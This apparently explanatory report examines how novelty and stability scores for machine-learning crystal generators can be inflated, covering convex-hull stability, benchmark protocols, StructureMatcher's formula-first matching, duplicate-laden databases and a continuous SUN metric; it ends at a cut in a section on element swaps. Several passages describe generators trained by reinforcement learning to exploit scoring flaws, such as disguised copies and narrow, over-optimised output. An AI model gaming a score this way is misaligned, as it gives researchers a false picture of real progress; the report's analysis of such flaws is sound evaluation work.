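# How novelty and stability scores for AI-generated materials can be gamed

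## What does a crystal generator produce, and how is it scored?

A crystal generator is a machine-learning model that proposes new crystalline materials. Researchers hope these models will find compounds for batteries, solar cells and catalysts faster than chemists can by trying candidates one at a time in the laboratory. A generator can produce thousands of proposals in a few hours, which is too many to check by synthesis, so the field ranks generators by computed scores. The most common score is the share of proposals that are stable, unique and novel (SUN).

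SUN can rise without the generator producing any new material. A copy of a known crystal can pass as new, and an unstable crystal can pass as stable. This report calls this "gaming", though there is usually less cunning involved than the word suggests. The term covers both unintended flaws in a score and tricks that a model learns when its developers train it to raise the score. Both depend on how the scoring works, so the report explains that first.

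### What comes out of the model

A crystal is a pattern of atoms that repeats in three directions, so one repeating box, called the unit cell, describes all of it. A generator outputs the shape and size of the unit cell and the element and position of each atom in it. For caesium chloride, the unit cell is a cube about 4.1 ångströms (Å) on a side, with a caesium atom at the corner and a chlorine atom at the centre. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.

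*A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni et al., 2025) describes MatterGen, a generator from Microsoft Research that other generators are often compared with. It represents a crystal as M = (A, X, L), where A lists the elements, X holds the atoms' positions and L is a 3×3 matrix whose columns are the three edges of the unit cell. Positions are given as fractions of those edges, so an atom at (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) is a fifth of the way along the first edge, three tenths along the second and halfway along the third.

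The same crystal can be described in endlessly many ways. Shifting the origin, rotating the cell, or treating two neighbouring boxes as one larger box changes numbers in the file but not the material. Directly comparing files therefore can't show whether a crystal is new. That requires a structure matcher, software that decides whether two crystals are the same within set tolerances.

Most generators learn from databases of known crystals. A popular training set is MP-20, which contains crystals with at most 20 atoms per cell from the Materials Project, an open database of computed structures. MatterGen is a diffusion model. Its neural network trains on known crystals that have been gradually corrupted, with atoms moved, cells distorted and elements masked, and learns to reverse the corruption. To generate a crystal, the network starts from pure noise and removes the noise over 1,000 steps.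 Other generators are language models that write crystals as text, or models that fill in a crystal's symmetry sites one by one.

Whatever their architecture, crystal generators are usually trained to make the observed crystals as probable as possible, an objective that does not reward novelty. *Crys-JEPA* (Liu, Kazeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that this keeps samples close to known materials and does not necessarily serve the goals of discovery.

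A crystal generator's output is harder to score than an ordinary model's predictions. A predicted hardness can be checked against a measured one, but a crystal that nobody has made has no measurements. The decisive test would be to make it. Any other score is a proxy, and Zeni and colleagues acknowledge that the main one is rough, since laboratories routinely make materials that the calculations class as unstable, while many materials calculated to be stable have not been made despite the best efforts.

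### Energies and the convex hull

The main proxy is energy. Density functional theory (DFT) is the standard quantum-mechanical method for computing the energy of an arrangement of atoms, but it is too slow to run on every output of every generator. Most large comparisons of generators now rely on machine-learned potentials, which are models trained on DFT results that estimate energies and forces much faster but somewhat less accurately.

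A freshly generated crystal usually has atoms slightly out of place, which makes its energy misleadingly high. Researchers therefore relax it, adjusting the atoms and the cell to lower the energy until the structure reaches a nearby minimum. The distance the atoms move is also a measure of the generated structure's quality. When Zeni and colleagues trained MatterGen and an older diffusion model, DiffCSP, on the same data, DFT relaxation moved MatterGen's atoms 0.021 Å on average, compared with 0.104 Å for DiffCSP's.

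A crystal is stable if its atoms could not lower their energy further by regrouping into other known materials, so a low energy alone is not enough.

Take two metals, A and B, and set the energy of each pure metal at zero, as is conventional. Suppose one compound is known, AB, at −0.50 electronvolts (eV) per atom. A generator now proposes A₃B, and its computed energy is −0.20 eV per atom. That is well below zero, so the compound is better off than a heap of separate A and B. But consider four atoms of it, three A and one B. They could split into two atoms of pure A and one unit of AB:

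2 × 0 + 2 × (−0.50) = −1.00 eV for four atoms, or −0.25 eV per atom.

The mixture's energy is −0.25 eV per atom and the candidate's is −0.20. The candidate is therefore 0.05 eV per atom above the lowest energy its atoms could reach, and it would release that energy by decomposing into the mixture.

On a chart with composition along the bottom and energy up the side, the best mixtures trace a line like a string pulled tight beneath the known compounds, running from A at zero down to AB at −0.50 and back up to B at zero. This line is the convex hull. A₃B is a quarter of the way across, where the string stands at −0.25. With more elements the string becomes a surface, but the rule carries over. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the hull value at a composition f is

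the minimum of Σ λⱼEⱼ, subject to Σ λⱼfⱼ = f, Σ λⱼ = 1 and every λⱼ ≥ 0,

where Eⱼ and fⱼ are the energy and composition of known phase j, and λⱼ is the fraction of the atoms that goes into it. In the example half the atoms go into A and half into AB. The energy above hull is the candidate's energy minus this minimum.

If A₃B had come out at −0.30 instead, it would have been 0.05 eV per atom below the hull. A compound on or below the hull counts as stable, and the hull would then be redrawn through A₃B. The hull is drawn using only compounds already in the reference set, the database of known structures that the evaluator has chosen, so a stability score is always relative to that set.

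Candidates slightly above the hull may still be viable. Diamond, for example, is metastable, meaning that it has a lower-energy alternative but no easy path to it. How far above the hull a material can persist depends on its chemistry, so any single cut-off is a compromise. Zeni and colleagues put the tolerance at 0.1 to 1 eV for some carbides and nitrides, but only thousandths of an eV for intermetallic compounds. They also note that the calculation assumes absolute zero and no applied pressure.

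### One structure through the benchmark

For years, each group scored its own generator with its own reference set, energy method and cut-off. In *LEMAT-GENBENCH*, Betala, Gleason and colleagues (2025) aimed to set one protocol for everyone. They tested 12 generators, taking 2,500 structures from each except CrystalFormer, for which only 1,000 were available. Suppose the A₃B above is one of the 2,500 structures from one generator.

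The crystal first goes through a validity filter, which rejects nonsensical structures. The file must be readable, and no two atoms may be closer than 0.7 Å. The mass density must be between 0.01 and 25 grams per cubic centimetre, the number of atoms per volume must fall within similar limits, and the cell edges must be between 1 and 100 Å long. The software must also be able to assign a symmetry group. Finally, the charges must balance, meaning that some plausible set of charges on the atoms adds up to zero. A₃B passes this last check automatically because it is an alloy of two metals.

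SMACT, an existing checker, accepted only 82.7% of a sample of database structures, so Betala and colleagues loosened the charge rule until 94.3% passed. Validity is easy to achieve, and most generators produce valid structures more than 90% of the time.

Three machine-learned potentials, MACE-MP, UMA and Orb-v3, then each estimate the energy of A₃B. Each potential has its own convex hull, which Betala and colleagues built by running that potential over all of LeMat-Bulk, a merged collection of about 5 million structures from several databases. If the three energies above hull are, say, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07, their mean of 0.05 is used to judge A₃B's stability.

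Giving each potential its own hull can cancel part of its error. Suppose a potential places all compounds of A and B 0.03 eV too low. A₃B would then seem to lie only 0.02 eV above a DFT hull. On the potential's own hull, AB is also 0.03 eV too low, which lowers the hull at A₃B to −0.265 eV. A₃B then seems to lie 0.035 eV above the hull, so half of the error has cancelled. Betala and colleagues tested this on structures with known DFT stability, using the F1 score, which is 1 when a method identifies all the stable structures and no unstable ones. At a cut-off of 0.01 eV per atom, the F1 score rose from 0.66 to 0.81 for Orb-v3 and from 0.67 to 0.83 for UMA, though many mistakes remained close to the cut-off.

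The structure matcher then checks whether A₃B is unique by comparing it with the same generator's other submissions in the same stability class. If A₃B appears ten times, only the first copy counts. Finally, the matcher checks novelty by searching for A₃B among the LeMat-Bulk entries of the same composition. If it finds no match, A₃B is novel. The result depends a good deal on how loosely the matcher is set, which the next section discusses.

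The two headline scores follow:

SUN = (structures at or below the hull that are also unique and novel) ÷ (all structures submitted)

mSUN = (structures more than 0 and at most 0.1 eV per atom above the hull that are also unique and novel) ÷ (all structures submitted)

A₃B would add one to the mSUN count and nothing to SUN. Invalid structures count in the denominators but not the numerators, so a model cannot improve its score by producing mostly invalid structures and a few good crystals. SUN and mSUN do not overlap in this benchmark, but in other work mSUN covers everything up to 0.1 eV per atom, including stable structures. The difference is small with current generators because few of their structures reach the hull.

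### What the scores look like

Of MatterGen's 2,500 submitted structures, 95.7% were valid. Nine hundred were metastable, 887 of those were unique, and 395 of the 887 were also absent from LeMat-Bulk, which gives an mSUN of 15.8%. Only 12 of the 2,500 were stable. All 12 were unique, but LeMat-Bulk already contained ten of them, which leaves two structures and a SUN of 0.1%.

The table gives Betala and colleagues' results for five generators, with counts in brackets. The last row is a control, made up of 2,500 draws from Materials Project crystals that the database marks as experimental.

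| Source of structures | Valid | Novel | Stable (at or below hull) | SUN | mSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatterGen | 95.7% | 70.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% (2) | 15.8% (395) |
| DiffCSP | 95.7% | 66.2% | 1.1% | 0.0% (1) | 9.3% (232) |
| WyFormer-DFT | 95.2% | 66.4% | 1.5% | 0.3% (7) | 8.3% (208) |
| PLaID++ | 96.0% | 24.2% | 6.4% | 0.9% (22) | 7.8% (194) |
| ADiT | 90.6% | 26.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% (0) | 1.0% (26) |
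| Known experimental crystals | 96.9% | 3.7% | 2.2% | 0.2% (4) | 2.3% (57) |

No generator reached a SUN of 1%, and the counts are so small that most differences in that column could be due to chance. Two successes in 2,500 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the data don't show which of MatterGen and DiffCSP has the higher SUN rate. Comparisons of mSUN are more reliable because they are based on hundreds of structures.

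The control row contains crystals that people have already made, so none of them is a discovery. They still scored an mSUN of 2.3%, higher than ADiT's, and a SUN of 0.2%, which is two more structures than MatterGen had. Either LeMat-Bulk lacks some known crystals or the matcher failed to recognise them. An mSUN of one or two per cent is therefore hard to distinguish from measurement noise, at least for a generator that mostly reproduces its training data.

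The same row shows that a strict score misses real materials as well as letting false ones through. Only 2.2% of the real materials in it counted as stable, and about a third were not within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull.

Stability and novelty also tend to trade off. About 70% of MatterGen's submitted structures were valid, unique and new to LeMat-Bulk, but the novel share was 45% among its unique metastable structures and two in twelve among its stable ones. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they pooled 100,000 crystals from ten generators and ranked them by distance from the training data. As the distance grew, novelty rose and stability fell, and the share of crystals that were both novel and stable hardly changed. A lightly disguised copy of a stable crystal avoids this trade-off and can raise a score, because it keeps the original's stability and is also counted as novel.

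Relaxing structures before scoring them can change how generators rank. Betala and colleagues score structures exactly as submitted because they think a good generator should produce relaxed crystals. They also report results in which UMA relaxes every structure and is the only model used to score it. ADiT's stable share then rises from 0.1% to 17.6%, and MatterGen's mSUN rises from 14.2% to 21.7%. Much of ADiT's low score therefore came from atoms slightly out of place rather than from fundamentally wrong structures. Its SUN still reached only 0.6%, because most of the structures that became stable were already known.

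At the strict threshold, even the choice of potential changes how many structures count as stable. Among MatterGen's unrelaxed submissions, 12 structures counted as stable using the three potentials together, compared with 32 using UMA alone.

### What "stable" means depends on who is counting

MatterGen's SUN of 0.1% is far below the 38.57% that Zeni and colleagues report in the original MatterGen paper, mostly because the definitions of stability differ. Zeni and colleagues call a structure stable if its energy, after relaxation with DFT, is within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull. Betala and colleagues would classify nearly all of those structures as metastable.

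Changing the threshold alone greatly changes the score. When Zeni and colleagues applied a cut-off of zero, SUN came to 1.7%, or 17 crystals out of 1,024. They give fair reasons for preferring a looser cut-off. Earlier work had placed the limit of metastability anywhere from 0.05 to 0.9 eV per atom, depending on the chemistry, and a cut-off of zero would have excluded the one material they made in the laboratory, which lies 0.024 eV per atom above the hull. Still, readers who see "stable" probably won't realize that it can include compounds that could release energy by decomposing.

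The 39% reported by Zeni and colleagues is more fairly compared with the benchmark's SUN and mSUN rates added together, which come to 15.9% for MatterGen. Betala and colleagues also tested a version trained on MP-20, a smaller dataset, for which Zeni and colleagues report 22%. After the structures are relaxed with UMA, the combined benchmark figure is 22.5%. The two groups used different reference sets, matchers and energy methods, so this agreement is closer than one would expect, but it suggests that definitions and training data explain most of the apparent drop from 39% to 0.1%.

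Even a crystal that passes the strict test may be unconvincing. Of the 17 that Zeni and colleagues examined and listed, three had no symmetry beyond the repetition of the cell, which is rare in nature. Two of those three, KCl₈ and AlI₇, also have formulas whose charges do not balance under the usual rules. A chemist would want much more evidence before believing in either.

*Topology-Stratified Materials Discovery with A Flow-Based Generative Model* (Zhou, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses a much weaker definition of thermodynamic stability. It counts a crystal as stable if its formation energy is below zero, which means only that the crystal has lower energy than the separate pure elements. The A₃B of the worked example passes at −0.20 eV per atom, and it would still pass at −0.01, where it would lie 0.24 eV per atom above the hull. The criterion excluded none of the 50,000 crystals from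 the paper's generator.

Zhou and colleagues add two tests that most groups skip. They check whether the crystal's vibrations would make it unstable, and whether it keeps its structure in a simulation at room temperature. Between 25.5% and 45.5% of the crystals passed every test, depending on which potential was used for the calculations. They present their SUN of 31.2% as the highest reported to date, but they calculated it from 10,000 structures that had already passed the formation-energy test. It isn't comparable with the scores in the table above, which have a different starting pool.

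### Two routes to a false score

Some false scores come from flaws in the measurement, which can inflate the result of any model. Even a generator that has never been exposed to the score benefits, because some of its output will be misjudged by chance. In the control row, 57 known crystals were counted as metastable, unique and novel, although no training was involved and nobody tried to fool the matcher. This can happen when the reference set is missing entries or when the matcher treats a trivial variant as a new crystal.

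Models can also learn to produce outputs that get false scores. Some developers go beyond imitating known crystals and use reinforcement learning, in which they score a model's outputs and adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This reinforces high-scoring outputs even when the scores are wrong. If the matcher wrongly passes one output in fifty, training can make that kind of output so common that it accounts for most of the score.

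PLaID++ shows why it is hard to tell from a table of results whether a generator has become more skilled or has retreated to a narrow range of safe, familiar chemistry. Its developers optimised it directly for SUN, with MP-20 as the reference set. It has the best SUN of the 12 generators, nine times MatterGen's by percentage. Its 22 successes were counted against LeMat-Bulk, a far larger reference set than MP-20, so some of the improvement carried over. But 18% of its submissions were valid crystals that repeated another submission, and its novelty was about a third of MatterGen's. Betala and colleagues describe it as over-optimised for stability. Greater skill and a narrower range would both raise the stable share, and SUN alone can't be used to work out how much each contributed.

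## When is a generated crystal only a copy of a known one?

Uniqueness and novelty both depend on judging whether two crystals are the same. The usual software can miss a close copy, and even good software can't recognise a crystal as known if it is missing from the database.

### One crystal, endlessly many files

The usual file for caesium chloride describes a cube 4.1 Å on a side, with caesium at (0, 0, 0) and chlorine at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Shifting the origin can put the same atoms at (0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75). Treating two stacked cubes as one box, or supercell, doubles one edge to 8.2 Å and the number of atoms to four. Replacing the original cube's third edge with a diagonal across one of its faces gives a slanted box for the same crystal. The new edge is 5.8 Å long and meets one of the others at 45°, and the chlorine sits at (0, 0.5, 0.5).

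All four files are correct. Agreeing on a standard box, such as the smallest one that repeats (the primitive cell), would make them match for a perfect crystal, but not for a slightly disturbed one. If one of the two chlorine atoms in the stacked cubes moves very slightly, the cubes differ, and the smallest repeating box has four atoms instead of two. Kurlin (2026) notes in *Duplicate dilemma* that a tiny disturbance can enlarge a primitive cell by any whole-number factor. Software can ignore shifts below some tolerance, but then the cell size jumps at that tolerance instead of at zero. Generators rarely place atoms perfectly, so these small shifts are common in their output.

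### How StructureMatcher compares two crystals

Most groups leave the judgement to StructureMatcher, a tool in the open-source Python library pymatgen. It works in four steps:

1. It compares the formulas. If the elements or their proportions differ, it declares the crystals different and stops.
2. It reduces both crystals to their primitive cells.
3. It looks for ways to lay one lattice over the other. With the default tolerances, edge lengths may differ by 20% and angles by 5 degrees.
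4. For each overlay it slides one set of atoms across the other, pairs atoms of the same element and measures the gaps. The crystals match if, in the best alignment, even the widest gap is within the site tolerance.

StructureMatcher's default site tolerance is 0.3 times the approximate spacing between atoms. It calculates this spacing as the cube root of V/N, where V is the volume of the cell and N is the number of atoms in it. For caesium chloride, V is 68.9 Å³ and N is 2, so the spacing is 3.25 Å and the tolerance is 0.98 Å. This is generous, at almost fifty times the average distance that DFT relaxation moved the atoms in MatterGen's structures.

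*All that structure matches does not glitter* (Martirossyan, Egg and colleagues, 2025) reports that work on crystal structure prediction, where a model has to find the arrangement for a given formula, generally uses even looser tolerances of 0.3, 0.5 and 10 degrees. The paper shows a visibly distorted prediction that counts as a match to the test crystal at those settings. A loose tolerance is lenient in structure prediction, where it raises the score because more predictions count as correct, but strict in a novelty test, where it lowers the score because more crystals count as known.

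Most generated crystals are never tested against StructureMatcher's wide tolerances, because it compares formulas first and theirs match nothing in the training data. *Continuous SUN (Stable, Unique, and Novel) Metric for Generative Modeling*, by Negishi, Park and colleagues (2025), compared 10,000 crystals from each of seven generators with the training part of MP-20. Of MatterGen's crystals, 91.6% counted as novel under StructureMatcher, and 81.6% had a formula that was absent from the training data. So about nine in ten of the novel crystals passed on their formula alone. Negishi and colleagues conclude that StructureMatcher mostly works as a formula checker.

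This makes it very easy to disguise a copy. Swapping an element or deleting one atom from a large supercell changes the formula, so StructureMatcher will classify the result as different from the original, however closely the remaining atoms line up.

### Where a yes-or-no answer breaks

Even when the formulas match, a tiny difference in an atom's position can decide whether a crystal counts as new. Suppose a crystal has ten atoms in a cell of 270 Å³, which gives a spacing of 3 Å and a site tolerance of 0.9 Å. A generated crystal counts as a copy if its worst-placed atom is 0.89 Å from the matching atom in the known crystal, but as new if that distance is 0.91 Å.

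The verdicts can also contradict one another. Take three versions of this crystal, A, B and C, in which a layer of atoms slides a little further each time. Suppose the widest gaps after the best alignment are these:

- A and B: 0.6 Å, a match
- B and C: 0.6 Å, a match
- A and C: 1.2 Å, no match

Crystal A can match crystal B, and B can match crystal C, without A matching C, so the matching is not transitive.

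The uniqueness score can depend on the order of the files. The usual rule counts a crystal as unique if it matches none of those before it. Suppose B matches both A and C, but A and C don't match each other. In the order A, B, C, only A passes, and uniqueness is 1/3. In the order A, C, B, both A and C pass, and uniqueness is 2/3. Negishi and colleagues tested the effect in practice by shuffling 10,000 crystals from CDVAE, an early generator, five times. Uniqueness ranged from 0.9940 to 0.9947, a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point, so file order can't explain much of the difference between published results.

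Kurlin raises a more fundamental objection. If any shift below a fixed threshold leaves a crystal "the same", and sameness is transitive, then a long enough chain of small shifts makes every crystal the same as every other. He instead calls two crystals the same only if rotation and translation can match all their atoms exactly, and otherwise measures how much they differ. I think his logic is right, but practical work still needs a threshold for near-duplicates because measurements contain noise and computers round numbers. The advantage of his measure is that a small shift changes it only a little.

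### Copies in the benchmark datasets

The datasets that generators learn from also contain copies. Carbon-24, for example, has 10,153 pure-carbon structures, and researchers use it as a small test that needs little compute. Martirossyan and colleagues compared its structures pair by pair. The default tolerances are too coarse to identify copies, so they searched for the tolerance at which each pair stopped matching. A large group of pairs still matched at tolerances close to zero, as copies would. They then set much tighter limits (0.002 for lengths, 0.025 for sites and 0.4 degrees for angles), grouped the copies and kept one from each group. This left 4,250 structures, or 42% of the dataset.

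In the carbon-24 dataset, 480 entries describe the same crystal and differ only in where the origin is placed. Another 353 entries describe a single crystal using unit cells of 6 to 16 atoms. With duplicates like these, a generator that imitated the dataset perfectly would repeat itself more than half the time.

Two other common datasets, perov-5 and MP-20, contain many polymorphs, which are different crystals with the same formula, like diamond and graphite. Developers usually split a dataset at random into training and test parts, so polymorphs of the same formula can end up in different parts. If a model generates the polymorph from its training data, a strict matcher marks it wrong even though the crystal is real, while a loose matcher may accept it if its atomic arrangement is similar to that of the test polymorph. Martirossyan and colleagues recommend keeping all polymorphs of a formula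 in the same part.

### Novel compared with what?

Even a perfect matcher would label a known crystal as new if the reference set didn't contain it. In *MC3D*, Huber, Minotakis and colleagues (2025) collected crystals from three mainly experimental databases and relaxed them with DFT, which gave 32,013 distinct structures. They could not find 6,490 of these, about a fifth, in the Materials Project. For 2,647 of the missing structures, the Materials Project had no entry with the same formula, so the matcher's tolerances cannot explain why they weren't found. If a generator reproduced one of the 6,490, a novelty test that used only the Materials Project would count it as new.

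Song, Pang and Cheng (2026) ran the widest check so far in *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database*. They merged 55 databases into one of 14.6 million distinct crystals, about 1.5% of which are in the Materials Project, and searched it for nine sets of proposed crystals. One set came from GNoME, Google's large deep-learning search for stable crystals, and three came from MatterGen. The generators CDVAE, FTCP and CrystaLLM (a language model that writes crystal files) produced one each. The other two came from simple baselines, one that exchanges ions in known compounds and one that enumerates structures at random.

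Song and colleagues applied four criteria, from strict to permissive. The examples in the table assume that the database contains zinc oxide in its common form, wurtzite. A space group is one of the 230 sets of symmetries that a crystal can have.

| Criterion | What must agree | A proposal that would match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fingerprint of the whole structure | Wurtzite ZnO, in any choice of cell |
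| 2 | Formula and space group | ZnO with wurtzite's symmetry but different bonding |
| 3 | Formula alone | ZnO in the rock-salt arrangement |
| 4 | Proportions of the elements and space group | Wurtzite gallium nitride, GaN |

When the fingerprint was used to search the Materials Project alone, 97.9% to 100% of the crystals in each set had no match. Random enumeration did as well as the trained generators, so a test of this kind is almost useless for judging a generator. When the search covered all 55 databases, the share of crystals with a match ranged from 3.3% for GNoME to 29.2% for CrystaLLM.

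Fewer crystals counted as new when they were compared by formula. For CrystaLLM, the share of crystals with a recorded formula rose from 11.8% against the Materials Project to 99.8% (499 of 500) against all 55 databases. The share for random enumeration was 16.7%, and the comparison is reasonably fair because both sets consist entirely of three-element compounds. The share was 34.0% for MatterGen, 60.0% for CDVAE and 91.0% for GNoME. GNoME's figure needs some care, because 87% of its crystals contain four or five elements, compared with 29% of the merged database. Few people have explored such formulas, so unrecorded ones are easy to find.

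Song and colleagues' headline figure, that 55% to 100% of each set is not new, is too severe because it includes matches under the fourth criterion. Two crystals can share proportions and a space group but have quite different arrangements, and Song and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the criterion an upper bound on the reuse of known structure types. The third criterion has a similar problem, since it would have counted diamond as known once graphite was known. "Known" is also a broad term here. Only 357,127 of the 14.6 million crystals come from experimental databases, and most of the rest are computed candidates that may never have been made.

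The fingerprint probably errs in the other direction, by missing some copies. It encodes which atoms are bonded to which, and this depends on how close two atoms must be to count as bonded. Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Crystal Structural Prototypes*, tested another bond-based identifier and found that it changed for up to 76% of structures when they varied that distance. The audit's results may reflect the same strictness. StructureMatcher found 8.4% of Negishi and colleagues' MatterGen crystals in the MP-20 training data alone, whereas the fingerprint found at most 2.1% of any set in the whole Materials Project. This comparison is only suggestive because the samples differ, but some of the 97.9% to 100% is probably due to the fingerprint and not just the small database. Fingerprints can also merge different crystals. Song and colleagues had to add a second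 key for zeolites, porous minerals with large frameworks, because the fingerprint alone would have reduced 126,578 of them to 281.

### The dispute over duplicates in databases

*Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases*, a December 2025 feature by D. S. Chawla in *Chemical & Engineering News*, describes work by Vitaliy Kurlin and Daniel Widdowson at the University of Liverpool, who search databases for crystals with the same geometry. According to a copy of the feature reposted on a Motley Fool forum, they found 1,224 pairs of exact duplicates in GNoME's database, along with 43 triplets and one quadruplet.

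That comes to about 1,300 surplus entries. Removing them would barely change GNoME's total of some 385,000 crystals listed as stable. It is unclear why the duplicates are exact. GNoME makes many of its candidates by replacing atoms in existing structures, and Widdowson said that the simulations afterwards should have moved the atoms, leaving near-duplicates at most. His remark implies that at least some of the duplicates contain different elements. If so, "duplicate" here means that the atoms' positions are identical, and StructureMatcher would have treated such pairs as different at its first step.

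The feature also covered experimental archives, including the Cambridge Structural Database, which holds over 1.4 million measured organic and metal-organic crystals. Kurlin and Widdowson's method flagged 8,343 near-duplicates there, or 0.92% of the structures they analysed. The database's curators, Johnson, Bruno and colleagues, replied in February 2026 with *Duplicate Dilemma*. They argue that an archive of published experiments should contain repeats, because scientists remeasure crystals at other temperatures, with better instruments or to check a result. Saulius Gražulis, who maintains the Crystallography Open Database, had made a similar point to the magazine about a structure published twice: "It is a historical fact, which we preserve".

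Kurlin answered in April. His strongest cases are five pairs in the Cambridge database whose coordinates are almost identical even though one metal differs, such as samarium in place of europium. Changing the metal should change the distances between atoms at least slightly, so nearly identical coordinates are a sign that someone copied a file. The palladium and platinum pair is less suspicious, because the original 1976 paper reported that the positions were not significantly different. Johnson and colleagues say that investigations led to updates or retractions for three structures. Kurlin counts two retracted papers and complains that journals dropped other cases when the scientists did not respond.

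The curators are more convincing about ordinary repeats, and Kurlin about the swapped metals. Neither argument does much to excuse duplicates in a list of predictions. Johnson and colleagues themselves distinguish a second measurement of a crystal, which can add information, from a second copy of a prediction, which only raises the count.

Duplicate entries in a reference set don't inflate novelty scores, since they only give the matcher more chances to find the original, but they do inflate counts of known materials. Huber and colleagues started with 478,203 usable entries from three databases and removed 197,105 as duplicates, many of them the same crystal listed in more than one database. They used StructureMatcher's default tolerances but compared only crystals with the same formula and space group, because they preferred keeping a few copies to losing a real polymorph. After relaxation,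 they found another 1,129 duplicates among 33,142 structures, because near-copies had reached the same energy minimum. A novelty test on unrelaxed crystals would miss these duplicates.

### Replacing the verdict with a distance

Kurlin and Widdowson's method describes a crystal by the distances between its atoms, which are the same whichever cell is chosen. Its simplest version is the average minimum distance (AMD). AMD₁ is the distance from an atom to its nearest neighbour, averaged over all the atoms in the cell. AMD₂ is the same average for the second nearest neighbour, and so on, usually up to the hundredth. In caesium chloride, every atom has eight neighbours at 3.55 Å and then six at 4.10 Å, so the list of AMD values begins with eight entries of 3.55, then six of 4.10. All four files from the start of this section give the same list.

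The structural distance between crystals x and y is the largest difference between their lists:

D(x, y) = maxₖ |AMDₖ(x) − AMDₖ(y)|

Averaging loses information, because two crystals with different atoms can have the same averages. The pointwise distance distribution (PDD) therefore keeps a separate row of distances for each kind of atomic surroundings, weighted by the share of atoms that have those surroundings. The method compares two such tables by their earth mover's distance. Turning one table into the other means moving weight between rows, and each move counts as the weight moved times the difference between the rows. The distance is the smallest possible total.

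The numbers in a small example come from Widdowson and Kurlin, in *Ultra-fast detection of (near-)duplicate structures across major crystal databases*. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, every atom has four neighbours at distance 1, so the table has one row, (1, 1, 1, 1), with weight 1. Now shift the atoms in every other line by 0.1, alternately left and right. Half of the atoms get the row (0.8, 1.005, 1.005, 1.2) and the other half get (1, 1, 1.005, 1.005). The largest change is 0.2 in the first row and 0.005 in the second, so the distance is

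0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.1025.

The smallest repeating cell has grown from one atom to four, which could cause errors in a method based on cells. The PDD distance stays small, and it can never exceed twice the largest shift, here 0.2. For the Cambridge database, near-duplicates were pairs with a PDD distance below 0.01 Å.

Both lists ignore the elements. Kurlin argues that geometry alone is enough to tell real crystals apart, since different elements produce slightly different distances between atoms. But most chemists would want a novelty score to take composition into account. Negishi and colleagues add a second distance for composition, which treats a formula as a set of element shares and measures the smallest total change needed to turn one set into the other. Exchanging two elements counts as a small change if they often replace each other in known crystals. They convert each distance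 D to D/(1 + D), which runs from 0 to 1, and combine the two with weights of about 0.78 for composition and 0.22 for structure.

| Wurtzite ZnO compared with | StructureMatcher | Composition distance | Structure distance (AMD) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, in a larger cell | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rock-salt ZnO | Different | 0 | 0.510 | 0.114 |
| Wurtzite GaN | Different | 0.875 | 0.108 | 0.699 |
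| Bismuth telluride, Bi₂Te₃ | Different | 0.915 | 0.783 | 0.881 |

StructureMatcher gives the same answer for the last three rows, but their distances differ. The combined distance depends heavily on the weights. Gallium nitride has nearly the same arrangement as the original zinc oxide crystal, with both elements swapped, yet it is six times as far from that crystal as zinc oxide in a very different arrangement is. Negishi and colleagues chose the weights so that the two distances would vary equally across the MP-20 test set. That is a sensible statistical rule, but it makes element swaps look very novel.

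### Continuous SUN

Negishi and colleagues use the combined distance d to build a version of SUN without cliff edges. For a generated crystal xᵢ among n crystals, and training crystals yⱼ, the three parts are:

- Uniqueness, cU(xᵢ) = the average of d(xᵢ, xⱼ) over the other n − 1 generated crystals
- Novelty, cN(xᵢ) = the smallest d(xᵢ, yⱼ) over all training crystals
- Stability, cS(xᵢ) = 1 at or below the hull, 1 − E/τ for an energy above hull E between 0 and τ, and 0 beyond τ

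The crystal's score is cSUN = cS^a × cU^b × cN^c. The exponents a, b and c set how much each part matters, and all default to 1. The generator's score is the average over its crystals.

The alloy A₃B from the previous section lies 0.05 eV per atom above the hull. With Negishi and colleagues' τ of 0.4289 eV per atom, its stability is 0.88. If its uniqueness is 0.85 and its novelty 0.30, it scores 0.88 × 0.85 × 0.30 = 0.22. A slightly distorted copy of a known crystal, with a novelty of 0.02 and the same other values, scores 0.015. Under the ordinary rules, that copy would score 0 or 1, depending on which side of the tolerance it fell. Shuffling the files also no longer changes the scores.

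The new score ranks generators differently. In the table, ordinary SUN uses StructureMatcher and counts any crystal up to 0.1 eV per atom above the hull as stable. The last row contains real database crystals held back from training.

| Source | Unique (StructureMatcher) | Average cU | SUN | cSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDVAE | 99.5% | 0.841 | 3.2% | 0.100 |
| MatterGen | 98.4% | 0.855 | 28.0% | 0.164 |
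| Chemeleon2 | 79.4% | 0.846 | 26.5% | 0.170 |
| ADiT | 88.4% | 0.845 | 6.8% | 0.026 |
| MP-20 test set | 99.4% | 0.855 | 90.2% | 0.150 |

CDVAE scores about a ninth as high as MatterGen on ordinary SUN but about three fifths as high on cSUN, mainly because τ is generous. Only 3.5% of CDVAE's crystals lie within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull, but many of the others earn partial credit for stability under cSUN. Negishi and colleagues set τ high enough to include 99.9% of the MP-20 test set, and they note that about 5% of the Materials Project's synthesised crystals lie even higher. They also warn that a permissive τ gives credit to crystals nobody could make. For example, of CDVAE's five most novel crystals, one failed a basic chemistry check and three more were predicted to be unstable.

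Anyone who uses cSUN has to choose τ, the three exponents, the balance between composition and structure, and the table of penalties for exchanging elements. Negishi and colleagues found that the ranking of most generators held up when they varied τ, but whether a generator beat the real crystals in the last row depended on how strongly the score counted against instability. Users also have to choose the reference set, and a known crystal that is missing from it can still look far from everything in it.

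Unlike ordinary uniqueness, continuous uniqueness (cU) also has the weakness that a few copies barely change it, because it is an average over thousands of crystals. Chemeleon2 produced duplicates far more often than CDVAE and still got the higher cU. In an extreme case, a generator could produce ten very different crystals 1,000 times each. Every crystal would be at distance zero from 999 others and far from the remaining 9,000, so cU would be only about 10% lower than for a set with no copies, while ordinary uniqueness would be 0.1%.

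## Is a known structure with its elements swapped a new material?

The easiest way to get a "novel" crystal is to replace an element in a known one. Because StructureMatcher compares formulas first, the new crystal counts as novel if nothing in the reference set has the same formula, regardless of where its atoms sit.

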